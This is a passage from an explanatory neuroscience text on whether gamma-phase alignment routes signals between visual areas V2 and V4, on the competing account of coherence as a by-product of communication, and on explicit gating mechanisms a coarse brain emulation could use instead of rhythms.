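Two thirds of the trials included pulses. In these trials, one pulse came in each cycle, at a random moment between 50 and 450 ms before the cycle ended. Each pulse was weak, at 15 or 25 microamperes, and probably made only a few V2 fibres fire once each. These spikes reached V4 about 9 ms later. Because the timing was random, they arrived at random phases of V4's gamma rhythm, so lapses of attention or changes in alertness could not have determined the phase. The earlier recordings could not rule this out.

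The volley disturbs the V4 recording when it arrives, so Drebitz and colleagues measured the phase 5 ms after the pulse, before the volley arrived, and projected it forward by 4.2 ms using each monkey's average gamma frequency. The average across the animals was 73.5 cycles per second, so the rhythm advances by about 111° in that time. If the frequency on a particular trial differed from the monkey's average by 10 cycles per second, the estimate would be off by about 15°. An error of that size would make a dependence on phase look weaker, but would not create one. The researchers defined 0° as the point in the cycle where the V4 cells at each site fired most.

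They then compared the quarter of the cycle in which pulses did the most harm with the quarter in which they did the least.

| | Pulse at the effective phase | Pulse at the ineffective phase | No pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the monkeys failed to respond | 31.9% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Reaction time, monkey B | 44.6 ms slower | 0.4 ms faster | Baseline |
| Reaction time, monkey T | 69.9 ms slower | 21 ms slower (not statistically significant) | Baseline |

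V4's own activity showed the same pattern. The volley made V4 cells fire extra spikes 10 to 15 ms after the pulse when V4's rhythm was between about 75° before its peak and 15° after it. This 90° window lasts about 3.4 ms at the monkeys' average frequency. Outside it, the extra firing fell off quickly and disappeared over much of the cycle.

Choosing the best and worst quarters after seeing the data guarantees some difference between them, even if phase has no effect. To allow for this, Drebitz and colleagues randomly reassigned the outcomes to phases 10,000 times, repeating the whole calculation. About 0.2 percent of these shuffles produced a difference in misses as large as the real one. For reaction times, the figure was about 0.05 percent in each monkey.

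The agreement between the measures is at least as persuasive. After adjustment to the time the volley reached V4, the most effective phase was 36° before the peak for extra spikes, 21° before it for the local field potential, 15° before it for reaction times and 1° after it for misses. These values span 37°, or about 1.4 ms, and lie where CTC predicts, near the point where the receiving cells are most excitable. They aren't independent confirmations, because all four came from the same animals and partly from the same trials, but chance results would be no more likely to fall near the peak than anywhere else in the cycle.

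Drebitz and colleagues also linked the extra spikes to the slower reactions. They took the trials in which a pulse arrived at the effective phase and sorted them by whether V4 had fired more than usual. In 105 trials with an ordinary number of spikes, the monkeys' reaction times did not change significantly. In the 36 trials with extra spikes, the monkeys reacted 56 ms more slowly than in comparable trials without a pulse, in which V4 had naturally fired a high number of spikes. The delay was therefore linked to the spikes added by the pulse, rather than to a high spike count alone.

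#### Other explanations for the effect

The pulse could have disrupted processing in V2, in which case V4's phase would matter only because it tends to follow V2's. In that case, pulses to a V2 group that represents an ignored object should have shown little dependence on V4's phase, because V4 hardly synchronizes with that group. They also should have done less harm, since the monkey did not need that group's signal. Drebitz and colleagues found no significant difference between pulses to attended and ignored groups in either respect. This also bears on CTC, since spikes from an ignored group affected V4 as much as spikes from an attended one when they arrived at the right moment.

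Electrical stimulation of visual cortex can make an animal see spots of light, which might have obscured the shapes. Producing such spots usually takes trains of pulses lasting several hundred milliseconds, and a spot near the attended shape should have interfered more than one near an ignored shape. The pulses did not change the monkeys' eye movements. When the researchers assigned imaginary pulses to trials without stimulation, reaction times did not depend on phase. The effect on reaction time was similar for gamma frequencies between 40 and 80 cycles per second and disappeared outside that range.

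#### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used two monkeys and one task. The analysis first kept the 57 of 79 recording sessions in which the monkey responded correctly in at least three quarters of trials. Across those 57 sessions, pulses raised the typical rate of misses from 6.7 to 11.0 percent in one monkey and from 4.3 to 6.9 percent in the other. The analyses of how phase affected misses, reaction times and V4 spikes then used only the 42 sessions in which pulses had raised the number of misses.

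Selecting sessions in this way exaggerates how much harm a pulse usually does, so 31.9 percent is not an estimate for a typical session. The selection does not explain the dependence on phase, because it took no account of phase. The V4 sites also had to show gamma power at least 70 percent above its level before the shapes appeared, and the researchers used only moments when gamma was stronger than its median level around the pulse. The 90° window therefore describes V4 when its rhythm is strong, and how excitability varies when the rhythm is weak remains an open question.

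The volleys were also artificial. A current pulse makes fibres fire almost simultaneously, so their spikes cluster about as tightly as possible. In the effective-weight formula, the benefit of alignment depends on how tightly the sender's spikes cluster and on the swing in the receiver's gain. The experiment therefore shows that V4's gain swings widely during a cycle, but not how tightly natural spikes cluster. If an attended V2 group's spikes are spread over half the cycle, alignment would change their influence much less than it changed the pulses' influence.

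The experiment tests whether the phase of these volleys matters, but not whether attention adjusts it, because the brain did not set their phase. In Fries's account, a sender's volleys pull the receiver's rhythm into step. Drebitz and colleagues found no substantial effect of the pulses on the progress of V4's rhythm, so their data do not show that step, though a few extra spikes may simply be too weak an input to shift the rhythm. The pulses also did not transmit a usable message. They made the monkeys miss or delay responses, but did not consistently increase false alarms, which one might expect if the spikes had created the appearance of a particular shape. The experiment shows that phase controls how much a volley disturbs V4. Phase plausibly controls the effect of useful signals too, because the same synapses carry both, but this is still an inference.

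The same group has since reported more data in a poster abstract for the FENS Forum, a European neuroscience meeting. *Gamma-phase relations between neurons determine the effectiveness of information routing* (Drebitz, 2026) repeats the V2 and V4 result and adds recordings from V1, in the middle layer, which receives input, and the upper layers, which receive signals from the middle layer. Much more information about the stimulus passed between the layers during sustained periods at the best phase relation than during stable periods at other phase relations. If a full paper bears this out, high coherence alone would not show that two groups of neurons communicate well, because coherence measures only whether their phase relation is stable, and they could be locked at a bad phase. However, the abstract gives no numbers, and the V1 result is a correlation because the researchers did not set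 the phase there.

### Coherence as a by-product

According to coherence through communication, the coherence recorded between brain areas results from signals being sent. Schneider, Broggini and colleagues (2021) worked out how this would happen in *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication based on connectivity*. When a neuron fires, it changes the voltage of the cells it contacts, both nearby and in other areas. A local field potential picks up these changes, including those too small to make a cell fire. If a group of neurons in V1 fires rhythmically, its rhythm therefore appears in the field potential around it and, a few milliseconds later, in the field potential in V4. The two recordings are coherent even if V4 has no rhythm of its own and no V4 cell fires in response.

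*Coherence turned upside down* (Max Planck Society, 2022) compares coherence between brain areas to the match between a person's call and the sound that reaches someone across the street. The sounds match even if the listener doesn't understand the language or a passing truck drowns out the words. Similarly, coherence is weak evidence that the receiving area uses the signal.

The account has a simple mathematical form, given by Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*. Suppose that the signal recorded in the receiving area is the sum of that area's own activity and a delayed copy of the sender's signal, multiplied by a fixed connection strength w:

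received signal = own activity + w × sender's signal, delayed

Let P(s) be the power of the sender's rhythm at some frequency, and P(r) the power of the receiver's own activity at the same frequency. Power grows with the square of a signal's size, so the sender adds w² × P(s) to the receiver's power. The square of the coherence is the fraction of the receiver's total power that comes from the sender:

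coherence² = w² P(s) / (P(r) + w² P(s))

The delay drops out because a fixed delay produces a stable phase difference, and coherence measures only that stability. The formula also has no term for the receiver's sensitivity at different phases. The connection passes the same share of the signal at every moment, so a in the routing formula never changes. Yet coherence can vary widely, because it rises if the sender's rhythm gets stronger or if the receiver's own activity at that frequency gets weaker.

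Schneider and colleagues compared this kind of prediction with recordings from macaques and mice. Changes in the strength of oscillations explained large changes in coherence across behavioural conditions, between frontal and parietal areas and between V1 and the thalamic nucleus that relays signals to it from the eyes. Their simulations and their optogenetic experiments, which used light to control genetically modified neurons, indicated that the coherence came mainly from arriving synaptic input and less from receiving cells firing in step with the sender.

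#### Why attention might raise coherence

One objection to this account comes from experiments on attention. Bosman and colleagues found that attention changed the coherence between V1 and V4 without changing the power of V1's gamma rhythm, which an account based on power alone could not explain. Dowdall and colleagues point out that attention did change the rhythm's frequency, and they show that this can be enough to change the coherence.

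Suppose, for illustration, that w is 0.2, so w² is 0.04, and that the sender's peak power is 5. The sender then contributes 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 to the receiver's power. If the sender's rhythm is at the frequency where the receiver's own power is highest, say 1, the squared coherence is 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. If attention shifts the sender's rhythm to a slightly higher frequency, where the receiver's own power is only 0.5, the sender still contributes 0.2, but the squared coherence rises to 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. Squared coherence has increased by about 70 percent, and coherence by about 30 percent, although the transmitted signal is unchanged.

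Dowdall and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, explained power, which is the squared coherence multiplied by the receiver's total power. In the example it equals 0.2 before and after the shift, as it should, because the sender's contribution has not changed. The measure works best when signals travel in one direction. When they travel in both, the delays interfere with each other and can hide what each area contributes. The standard methods for separating the two directions have their own biases, and noise in the sender's recording can make the influence appear to run from receiver to sender.

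The simulations also tested how the receiver responds to different frequencies. Some neurons and circuits resonate, amplifying inputs close to a preferred frequency, while others integrate, adding up inputs without preferring any rhythm. If a receiver resonates at exactly the frequencies where its own activity is strongest, a shift in the sender's frequency weakens the sender's contribution and the receiver's own power together, so their ratio stays the same. In the simulations, only the integrating receiver reproduced the coherence changes found in the attention experiments. This is evidence against resonance as the explanation for those experiments, including the kind of frequency-tuned receiver Akam and Kullmann built.

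Fries agrees with Dowdall and colleagues that attention makes V1's gamma rhythm slightly faster, but they disagree about the effect. In Fries's theory, the faster rhythm gets ahead of competing rhythms and entrains the receiving area. In the by-product account, it moves V1's signal to a frequency where V4's own activity masks less of it. Coherence recordings can't distinguish these accounts, because both predict that coherence will rise.

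#### Whether the pulse experiment refutes the by-product account

The pulse experiment shows that V4's response to a given volley depends on when the volley arrives, which contradicts the assumption of a fixed w. The formula describes field potentials and leaves out any multiplication of the input by a rhythmic gain, a simplification that was wrong for V4's spikes in that task. The experiment does not show that recorded coherence causes communication. The coherence between V1 and V4 could still be mostly a by-product, even though phase affects how well a signal gets through.

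The two camps disagree about whether gamma-rhythmic input makes cells in the next area fire. Roberts, Äijälä and colleagues (2026), in *Broadband synergy versus oscillatory redundancy in the visual cortex*, argue from earlier work, much of it by members of the same team, that gamma signals may not affect spiking downstream. In that case, gamma would mainly produce voltage changes too small to trigger spikes, which a field potential would record as coherence. Drebitz and colleagues, by contrast, found extra V4 spikes after a single weak volley. But even at the effective phase, their electrical pulses raised V4's firing clearly above normal in only about a quarter of the trials in the reaction-time analysis. If natural gamma volleys are less well synchronized than electrical ones, many of them may fail to trigger spikes. A test would have to count the spikes that follow natural volleys of known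 synchrony arriving at different phases.

### Selecting signals without aligning phases

Vinck and colleagues consider four mechanisms that could coordinate activity in different areas in time. These are CTC; coherence through communication, in which the signal passes along linearly and coherence follows; resonance; and nonlinear integration, in which the receiver's response to several inputs together differs from the sum of its responses to each alone. They regard resonance and nonlinear integration as viable ways to communicate selectively. They cite three kinds of evidence against CTC: analyses of which layers and cell types fire in phase with rhythms, variation in rhythms between networks and brain states, and the difficulties of computational models. They propose instead that unexpected signals travel forward when brief, non-rhythmic bursts are amplified, and that gamma and beta rhythms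 are steady states that help to sustain information.

*Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input* provides some evidence for resonance from an experiment that controlled the input directly, using light to drive cells in the visual cortex of anesthetized cats. Constant light was enough to produce a strong gamma rhythm. As the light slowly increased, the rhythm began at a threshold and then became stronger and faster. As the title indicates, the resonance favoured input that was coherent with it. A favoured rhythm can therefore arise from the local circuit's response to stronger drive, which also changes the frequency without any separate mechanism for adjusting phase. But anesthetized animals do not attend to anything, so the experiment cannot show that the brain uses this preference for selection.

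Histed and Maunsell (2013), in *Cortical neural populations can guide behavior by integrating inputs linearly*, provide evidence against any general need for precise timing. They manipulated the activity of cells in the mouse cortex and found that the animals' behaviour could depend only on the total number of spikes, regardless of when the inputs arrived. This suggests that mice make decisions more by summing inputs than by admitting them only at one phase.

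The mouse and monkey results are compatible if spike timing matters only when signals compete. The mice had to detect activity, whereas the monkeys had to follow one shape while a competing shape fell inside the same V4 receptive fields. A brain with a single relevant signal can add up every spike. CTC is a theory about competing signals, so the mouse result limits where the theory could apply more than it refutes it. The result does show that routing by phase cannot be the only way spikes influence behaviour.

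#### Broadband activity and missing gamma rhythms

Roberts and colleagues compared gamma rhythms with broadband activity, which covers a wide range of frequencies without a peak and tends to rise and fall with firing rates. Using recordings from V1, V2 and V3 in two people and from V1 and V4 in one macaque, they measured how much information each kind of activity carried about the category of image the subject was viewing. This information emerged first in broadband activity, 28 to 50 ms after the image appeared, depending on the subject. It emerged in the gamma rhythm between 60 and 80 ms and lasted longer there.

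Roberts and colleagues also asked how information from recordings at two sites combines. Two signals are redundant if they carry the same information, and synergistic if together they reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. In an extreme case of synergy, two switches carry information only through whether they match. Gamma was mostly redundant and broadband activity much more synergistic, both within areas and, in the two people, between them. The researchers infer that gamma rhythms relay or sustain information, while nonlinear processing depends on broadband activity. They also caution that synergy is a statistical description, and that changes in attention or arousal could produce it too.

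In the macaque, the analysis found a gamma component at all 63 electrodes in V1 and at none of the 63 in V4. The broadband signals of V1 and V4 still shared information about the image in about 91 percent of electrode pairs. If V4 can process V1's signal without a detectable gamma rhythm, gamma phase is not necessary for communication between them. But the finding comes from a single animal, and two areas could share information about an image because both respond to it. V4 also shows gamma in other conditions. In the pulse experiment, 119 of 162 V4 sites had the required rise in gamma power while the monkeys tracked shapes. V4's rhythm seems to depend on the image and the task, so any routing by gamma phase in V4 would be possible only some of the time.

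Besosa, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*, review similar doubts about gamma, mainly from work on the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They note that in visual cortex the strength and coherence of gamma vary greatly with an image's contrast and size, and that in awake animals under natural conditions gamma synchrony is often weak, intermittent or absent. They argue that frequencies set by local excitation and inhibition can't also serve as independently programmable channels for routing. This argument counts against theories that assign each frequency band its own task, but less against CTC, which does not need a channel independent of the local circuit. Attention could change the drive to a V1 group, which could change the group's frequency and, in turn, which group captures V4. The frequent absence of gamma is a bigger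 problem for CTC, because a general routing mechanism should work for most images.

#### Coherence and communication from a common cause

Another possibility is that coherence and communication both result from a third process. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* derives both from normalization, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. In the theory's model of V1 and V2, normalization produces resonance at certain frequencies, where coherence between the areas peaks and V1's activity best predicts V2's. Normalization also suppresses weakly driven neurons, which reduces the number of independent patterns of activity that pass between the areas.

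Coherence would then be a good sign of communication without controlling it. It agrees with predictability and the number of patterns partly because the theory computes all three from the same table of shared power between neurons. Showing that communication depends on phase, as it did in the pulse experiment, would need separate evidence, because a receiver can resonate without being most excitable at one point of the cycle.

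Nearly all this evidence comes from a few areas of visual cortex, and most of it from monkeys. Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain* that a lack of empirical validation, particularly at the scale of the whole brain, has hampered agreement on how oscillations govern communication. Even if phase decides which shape's signal reaches V4 in a macaque, it may not route signals between human frontal areas and the hippocampus, for example.

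### What each outcome would mean for an emulation

Whether a coarse emulation that averages away the gamma cycle would still send the right signals to the right places depends on how the brain selects signals.

| How the brain selects signals | What happens if the gamma cycle is left out | What a coarse emulation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of phases, as in CTC | Competing signals get through | A gate that stands in for the alignment |
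| Resonance | The receiver can no longer favour one frequency | A gate set by the frequency and strength of the sender's rhythm |
| Nonlinear integration of brief bursts | Routing survives only if the model still represents the bursts | Short enough time steps and nonlinear units |
| Changes in firing rates, with coherence as a by-product | Nothing, as far as routing is concerned | No replacement for the rhythm |

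If coherence is a by-product, an emulation could omit it without affecting routing. The emulation's field potentials would lack the coherence that electrodes record in a brain, but each signal would have the same influence as it does in the brain. The emulation would still have to reproduce whatever selects the signals, such as a higher firing rate for the attended group.

The evidence so far best fits a mixed outcome. The gain of V4 cells seems to depend strongly on gamma phase, at least when the rhythm is strong, but nobody has shown that attention selects signals by adjusting that phase. If it does not, natural signals would arrive at varying phases, and the effect of phase would average out over many cycles. A model with a constant connection strength would then route signals correctly on average but miss the variation between cycles. If attention does adjust the phase, a constant strength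 would give the ignored signal too much weight.

Nonlinear integration creates a problem that a gate would not solve. In recordings by Roberts and colleagues, broadband activity carried information about the image roughly 15 to 30 ms before gamma did. An emulation that averages over 100 ms merges these stages into one value, which no later gate can separate. It would need shorter time steps even if it never had to represent a gamma cycle.

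The pulse experiment makes it harder to dismiss phase altogether, so a builder who omits both the rhythm and a gate assumes that attention does not use V4's sensitivity to timing. An experiment could test this by shifting the phase of an attended group's natural volleys without changing their number, and checking whether the monkey starts to respond to the ignored shape.

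## How an explicit gate routes signals without a rhythm

Neuroscientists have proposed several ways for a brain to route signals without aligning the rhythms of two groups of neurons. In each, something separate from the signal changes how strongly the signal affects the receiving group, as a gate does in a model. The builder of a coarse emulation could copy these mechanisms. If some part of the brain does use one of them, a gate also describes that part more faithfully than a rhythm would.

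| Mechanism | What controls the gate | What the gate multiplies | How fast it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifter circuit | Control neurons outside the pathway | The strength of individual connections | About 50 ms |
| Detailed balance | A command signal that weakens local inhibition | The inhibition that normally cancels a pathway's excitation | Quickly for steady firing, but brief bursts get past it |
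| Dendritic disinhibition | Inhibitory cells that silence other inhibitory cells | The input to one part of a receiving cell | Probably tens of milliseconds |
| Basal ganglia and thalamus | Competition between possible actions | Connections between areas of the cortex | About 50 ms per selection |
| Gating pulses | A separate chain of neurons | A group's whole input, by 0 or 1 | 4 to 8 ms |

### Shifter circuits

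A person can recognise a letter wherever it falls on the retina, even though each position excites different cells in V1. In *Shifter circuits*, Anderson and Van Essen (1987) proposed that the brain solves problems of this kind by controlling the flow of information between successive arrays of neurons. In *A Neurobiological Model of Visual Attention and Invariant Pattern Recognition*, Olshausen, Anderson and Van Essen (1993) developed the idea into a model in which attention selects a window of the image and always sends its contents to the same high-level cells.

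The cells that do the selecting, called control neurons, do not carry the image. They multiply the connections that carry it:

output(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j) × input(j), where w(i, j) = Σₖ c(k) × Γ(i, j, k)

Here c(k) is the activity of control neuron k, between 0 and 1, and Γ(i, j, k) is how strongly that neuron acts on the connection from input j to output i. Suppose there are five inputs and three outputs. One control neuron opens the connections from inputs 1, 2 and 3 to outputs 1, 2 and 3, respectively, and another opens those from inputs 3, 4 and 5 to the same outputs. Turning the first off and the second on moves the window of inputs that reaches the outputs two places to the right, without changing the order of the image.

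In the simplest version of the model, an experimenter sets the control neurons by hand. In a more complete version, each control neuron receives input from a blurred copy of the scene and inhibits the others, so the one whose window contains the strongest blob wins. Olshausen and colleagues tested this on a 22 × 22 grid containing the letters A and C. The window settled on the A, which was brighter. A memory network recognised the letter and helped adjust the window's position. The winning control neuron then shut itself off, which allowed the window to move to the C.

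People need about 50 ms to move their attention to a new place, so the control neurons have to switch at least that fast. Olshausen and colleagues suggested that the parietal cortex, an area involved in attention, marks the places worth attending to, but its cells take about 100 ms to respond, which is too slow. They therefore suggested that the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure whose cells respond in 40 to 50 ms, supplies a quicker but cruder map.

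In the model, the control neurons are in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus connected in both directions with all the visual areas the model includes. If each control neuron controlled about 1,000 synapses, the first stage would need about 250,000 control neurons and the second about 175,000, which could fit in the pulvinar. But each position in the image corresponds to hundreds of cells, so the pulvinar would need help from other neurons to reach them all.

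When Olshausen and colleagues wrote, they knew of no direct evidence for gating in visual cortex, but they listed several mechanisms that could produce it, such as inhibition that cancels an input on the receiving cell. The indirect evidence included an experiment in which Moran and Desimone placed two bars in the receptive field of a V4 cell and trained monkeys to attend to one. The cell's response to the other bar fell sharply. Both a shifter circuit and communication through coherence would produce this result. Damage to the pulvinar impairs attention, as the shifter model predicts, but animals with this damage recognise simple patterns about as well as before. Olshausen and colleagues argued that the tests were too easy to reveal a loss of detail.

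*A Unifying Mechanistic Model of Selective Attention in Spiking Neurons* provides newer support with a simulation of a large hierarchical network that routes attended signals and reproduces five effects of attention found in experiments, including receptive fields that shrink and shift. This agreement makes the mechanism plausible, though a rhythmic model might reproduce the same results.

Olshausen and colleagues also gave a reason to prefer control neurons to synchrony. If synchronous firing sets the connection strengths, no cell's activity represents which connections are open at a given moment. In their model the control neurons do represent this, so another area could read the attended object's location and size from their activity, or redirect attention by exciting different control neurons. This would be useful to a brain, though that isn't evidence that brains work this way. It is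 certainly useful to someone building an emulation, who could inspect the gates to see what the model is attending to.

### Balanced inhibition

*Gating multiple signals through detailed balance of excitation and inhibition* (Vogels and Abbott, 2009) describes pathways that are closed by default. As in Akam and Kullmann's rhythmic receiver, inhibition from nearby cells cancels the excitation that a steady signal produces. "Detailed" balance means that this cancellation holds separately for each pathway. A command signal opens one pathway by making its inhibitory cells less responsive, so that pathway's signal gets through without a rhythm.

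In the simulations by Vogels and Abbott, two signals arrived at one receiving group. Reducing the responsiveness of one signal's inhibitory cells to 15 percent of normal made the receiving group's firing follow that signal, with a similarity above 85 percent by their measure. Making the same adjustment for the other signal switched the output to it. When each input fibre carried only one signal, a single cell could gate fewer than about 20 signals. This limit disappeared when each fibre could carry any of 40 signals and only five were present at a time.

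If local inhibition was too weak, signals leaked through the gate while it was off. If the receiving group was too excitable, it responded to the command itself even when no signal had arrived.

A third weakness is that, although this mechanism selects quickly between steady firing rates, it fails to block changes that last up to a few tens of milliseconds (Kremkow, Aertsen and Kumar, 2010, *Gating of Signal Propagation in Spiking Neural Networks*). Inhibition reaches the receiving cells slightly later than excitation does, so a sudden burst can make them fire before the inhibition cancels it.

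Kremkow and colleagues used this delay as a gate. In a simulated network of about 28,000 neurons, inhibition normally followed excitation by 2 ms. A volley of 60 spikes with a spread of 3.5 ms got through, and a looser volley with a spread of 7 ms died out. When a small control pulse made the inhibitory cells fire earlier, the tight volley failed too. A pulse of the opposite sign delayed or silenced the inhibitory cells, and the loose volley then got through. The gate was closed at a delay of about 1 ms and open at about 2 ms. This gate works without a rhythm, but it depends on timing even finer than gamma phase, so a coarse emulation could represent only its result.

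*Precise excitation-inhibition balance controls gain and timing in the hippocampus* cites strong correlations between excitation and inhibition in single cells, for example in auditory cortex during series of tones and in the cortex that processes touch when researchers move an animal's whiskers. These recordings show that the closed state is realistic. To show that the brain uses this state for routing, an experiment would have to record the balance shifting for one pathway while the others stayed balanced.

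### Disinhibition of dendrites

Yang, Murray and Wang proposed in 2016 that the brain opens and closes pathways at dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. Wang describes the proposal in *Theory of the Multiregional Neocortex* (2022).

The circuit has three kinds of inhibitory cell. One kind acts near the cell body and controls a neuron's output, another acts on the dendrites and controls its input, and the third inhibits the dendrite-targeting cells. In a process called disinhibition, a control signal excites cells of the third kind, which silence the dendrite-targeting cells so that they stop inhibiting the dendrites. Input to those dendrites can then affect the neuron.

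Disinhibition can select a pathway only if inputs from different areas arrive on different parts of the dendrites, and if separate sets of inhibitory cells control those parts. The proposal predicts both. Neither had been firmly established when Wang wrote, though he considers the three-part circuit itself well supported by experiments. In mice and monkeys, the proportion of inhibitory cells that control input increases from early sensory areas to higher ones, as one might expect if higher areas have more pathways to choose between.

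Wang gives no switching time. A branch can't open faster than its inhibition fades, which takes roughly 10 ms in the network of Kremkow and colleagues, and the control signal must first pass through two sets of inhibitory cells. A reasonable guess for the switching time is a few tens of milliseconds.

This gate is easy to write in a population model, because each pathway ends on its own set of branches and needs only its own multiplier. Wang also lists an idea that would be harder to represent with multipliers, in which a receiving area responds only to certain combinations of activity in the sending area. For example, if it responds to the difference between two cells, activity that raises both equally has no effect on it. The sender could then route a signal by changing the pattern of its firing while keeping its average rate the same. A model with one average per group would not contain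 the information needed for this routing.

### The basal ganglia and thalamus

The basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, help select actions. Their output cells fire continuously, which inhibits parts of the thalamus. To select an action, the basal ganglia pause this inhibition for one part of the thalamus, which can then influence the cortex. Some theorists think the brain selects routes between cortical areas in the same way.

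Spaun, a brain model that Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published in 2012, routes signals through explicit gates. It has about 2.5 million spiking neurons and performs eight tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and repeating lists of numbers, which it writes with a simulated arm. Its basal ganglia compare the current activity of its cortical areas with a set of conditions, each paired with an action, such as passing the contents of the visual area to working memory. They select the action whose condition matches best, and the thalamus opens the corresponding connection.

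Models of human thinking usually allow about 50 ms for one selection of this kind, or two gamma cycles at 40 per second. This gate is well suited to switching between the steps of a task. It could not easily separate two signals that alternate within a single gamma cycle, but nobody proposes using it for that.

Spaun is also a reminder that gates do not belong only to coarse models. It simulates individual spikes and still routes by gating.

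### Gating pulses

The fastest of the proposals separates the content of a signal from the processing that synapses perform on it and from the control of where it goes. In *A Unified Framework for Information Coding*, Sornborger and Tao (2014) represent the content as the firing rates of several groups of neurons. Each group fires only if its total input exceeds a threshold that an ordinary signal is too weak to reach alone. A pulse from separate neurons raises the receiving group exactly to its threshold, so any signal that arrives during the pulse produces firing in proportion to its strength. The pulse is added to the signal, but because of the threshold it has the effect of multiplying the signal by 1 when the pulse is present and by 0 when it is absent.

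The transfer can preserve the signal exactly. Suppose the sending group's rate starts at A and decays with the synapses' time constant τ, which is 3 to 11 ms for common fast excitatory synapses. During a pulse of length T, the receiving group's rate rises to

S × A × (T/τ) × e^(−T/τ)

where S is the strength of the connection. For the receiving group to end up at A, S must equal (τ/T) × e^(T/τ). If the pulse lasts exactly τ, S is about 2.72. The rates in the next layer are then

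new rates = P × K × old rates

K is the matrix of relative connection strengths and does the processing. P contains only 0s and 1s and records which groups received a pulse. In one of Sornborger and Tao's circuits, three fixed sets of connections each rotate a point in space by 36° around a different axis. The order of the pulses determines the order of the rotations, so the same wiring can carry out any sequence of them.

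*Graded, Dynamically Routable Information Processing with Synfire-Gated Synfire Chains* (Wang, Sornborger and Tao, 2015) describes an explicit gate built from spiking neurons. One chain of groups passes along a volley of fixed size, and each volley opens the matching group in a second chain, which carries the signal. In the paper's decision circuit, pulses lasted 7.5 ms and started 4 ms apart, so the signal reached each new group in less time than the synapses' 5 ms time constant. Signals of different strengths kept their strengths across 12 groups. Varying the connection strengths by 5 percent or the pulse timing by 10 percent made little difference, even with only 100 neurons per group. The decision circuit could read in a changing signal, transform it, copy the result onward only if one component was large enough, and then shut itself down.

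Sornborger and Tao describe their framework as closely related to communication through coherence, since both depend on brief periods when a group of neurons is easy to excite. But in a pulse-gated circuit, a separate generator provides those periods, and the signal's own rhythm plays no part. Repeated pulses can still produce rhythms. Sornborger and Tao's memory circuit passes a signal around a ring of six groups and reads it out three times per turn, so it has a slow rhythm and a fast one. An electrode in such a circuit could record coherence that did not come from two independent rhythms aligning.

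### Evidence for gates between V2 and V4

Drebitz and colleagues designed their pulse experiment to test phase, but its results also bear on these proposals. If attention closed a gate on the connections from V2 cells that represent an ignored shape, volleys from those cells should have affected V4 less than volleys from cells that represent the attended shape. The researchers found no significant difference.

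That counts against a strong gate on these connections, whether control neurons or disinhibited dendrites operate it. Detailed balance is harder to rule out, because it lets through bursts as brief as these volleys. A weak gate is also possible, since an experiment with two monkeys could easily miss a difference of 30 percent. The result applies to one connection in one task, so the basal ganglia could still gate connections between higher areas.

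An emulation could contain two kinds of gate. If V4 uses phase to route signals, a gate there would replace the brain's mechanism with a different one. A gate between frontal areas would model what the brain already does, if routes between those areas depend on the basal ganglia.

### Replacing the rhythm step by step

The procedure for replacing a rhythm is the same whichever mechanism the builder has in mind. In the routing formula, each sending group contributes a × W × r to the receiving group's drive. The builder has to find the value of a for every pathway in every situation, and then find a rule that produces those values while the model runs.

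The first step is to list the pathways. Wang reports that about 65 percent of the possible connections between the macaque areas studied so far exist, with strengths that span five orders of magnitude. A complete list would be long, but the weakest connections might not need gates. The list needs a separate entry for each group of cells that can compete with another, not just one for each pair of areas. In the dot task, signals from both dots travel from V1 to V4, so a single gate between those areas would open or close for both dots together.

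The second step is to estimate each pathway's effective weight in each condition, such as "attend left" and "attend right". This weight is the change in the receiving group's drive per extra spike from the sending group. Ordinary recordings can mislead because activity in two areas may rise and fall together when both respond to the same image. Stimulating the sending group directly avoids this problem. Fibre counts don't provide the weight because they measure wiring, not the physiological strength of the synapses.

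The third step is to fit a controller that outputs the weights. Its inputs should come from the emulation's own activity, such as activity in the groups that represent the instruction. If a programmer sets the gates from outside, as the experimenter did in the simplest shifter circuit, the programmer chooses what the emulated brain attends to. The controller could be modeled on the competition between control neurons in the fuller shifter model, or on how Spaun matches conditions to actions.

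The fourth step is to multiply the population rates by the weights as the model runs. Software can switch a gate in a single time step, faster than a brain can, so each gate needs a time constant. With a time constant of 50 ms, a gate completes 95 percent of a switch in 150 ms, the time Akam and Kullmann's rhythmic receiver took to reach full accuracy after a switch.

The last step is to test the model on conditions not used to fit it, such as new contrasts or a new pair of objects. A model whose gates always equal 1 should be tested on the same conditions. If it does equally well, changes in firing rate explain the routing and the gates are unnecessary.

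```
# Fit, using the training conditions only
for each condition c:
    for each pathway p:
        weight[p, c] = change in receiver's drive per extra spike from p
        gate[p, c]   = weight[p, c] / W[p]
controller = fit(population rates in c -> gates in c)

# Run, at every time step dt
target = controller(r)
a = a + (dt / tau) * (target - a)
for each receiving group j:
    drive[j] = sum over pathways p into j of a[p] * W[p] * r[sender of p]
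r = update_rates(r, drive)

# Check, on the conditions left out of the fit
compare the model's rates and responses with the recorded ones
```

Population models can gate signals in a limited way without a controller. *A model of individualized canonical microcircuits supporting cognitive operations* describes a circuit of three populations, each represented by its average activity. A weak, brief input barely changes the circuit's output, a strong, brief one passes through, and a longer one leaves the circuit in a new stable state that can serve as a memory. The input's strength and duration determine whether the gate opens. In the dot task, both inputs may be equally strong and last equally long, so a circuit like this could not choose between them without an outside signal.

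### An example with two pathways

Suppose the left-dot and right-dot groups each fire at 10 spikes per second, and both pathways have an anatomical strength of 1. The person attends to the left. The left group's rhythm is aligned with the receiving group's, and the right group's runs at a different frequency. With the swings of 0.8 used earlier, the left pathway has an average weight of 1.32 and the right pathway 1.00, so the receiving group gets an average drive of 13.2 from the left and 10 from the right.

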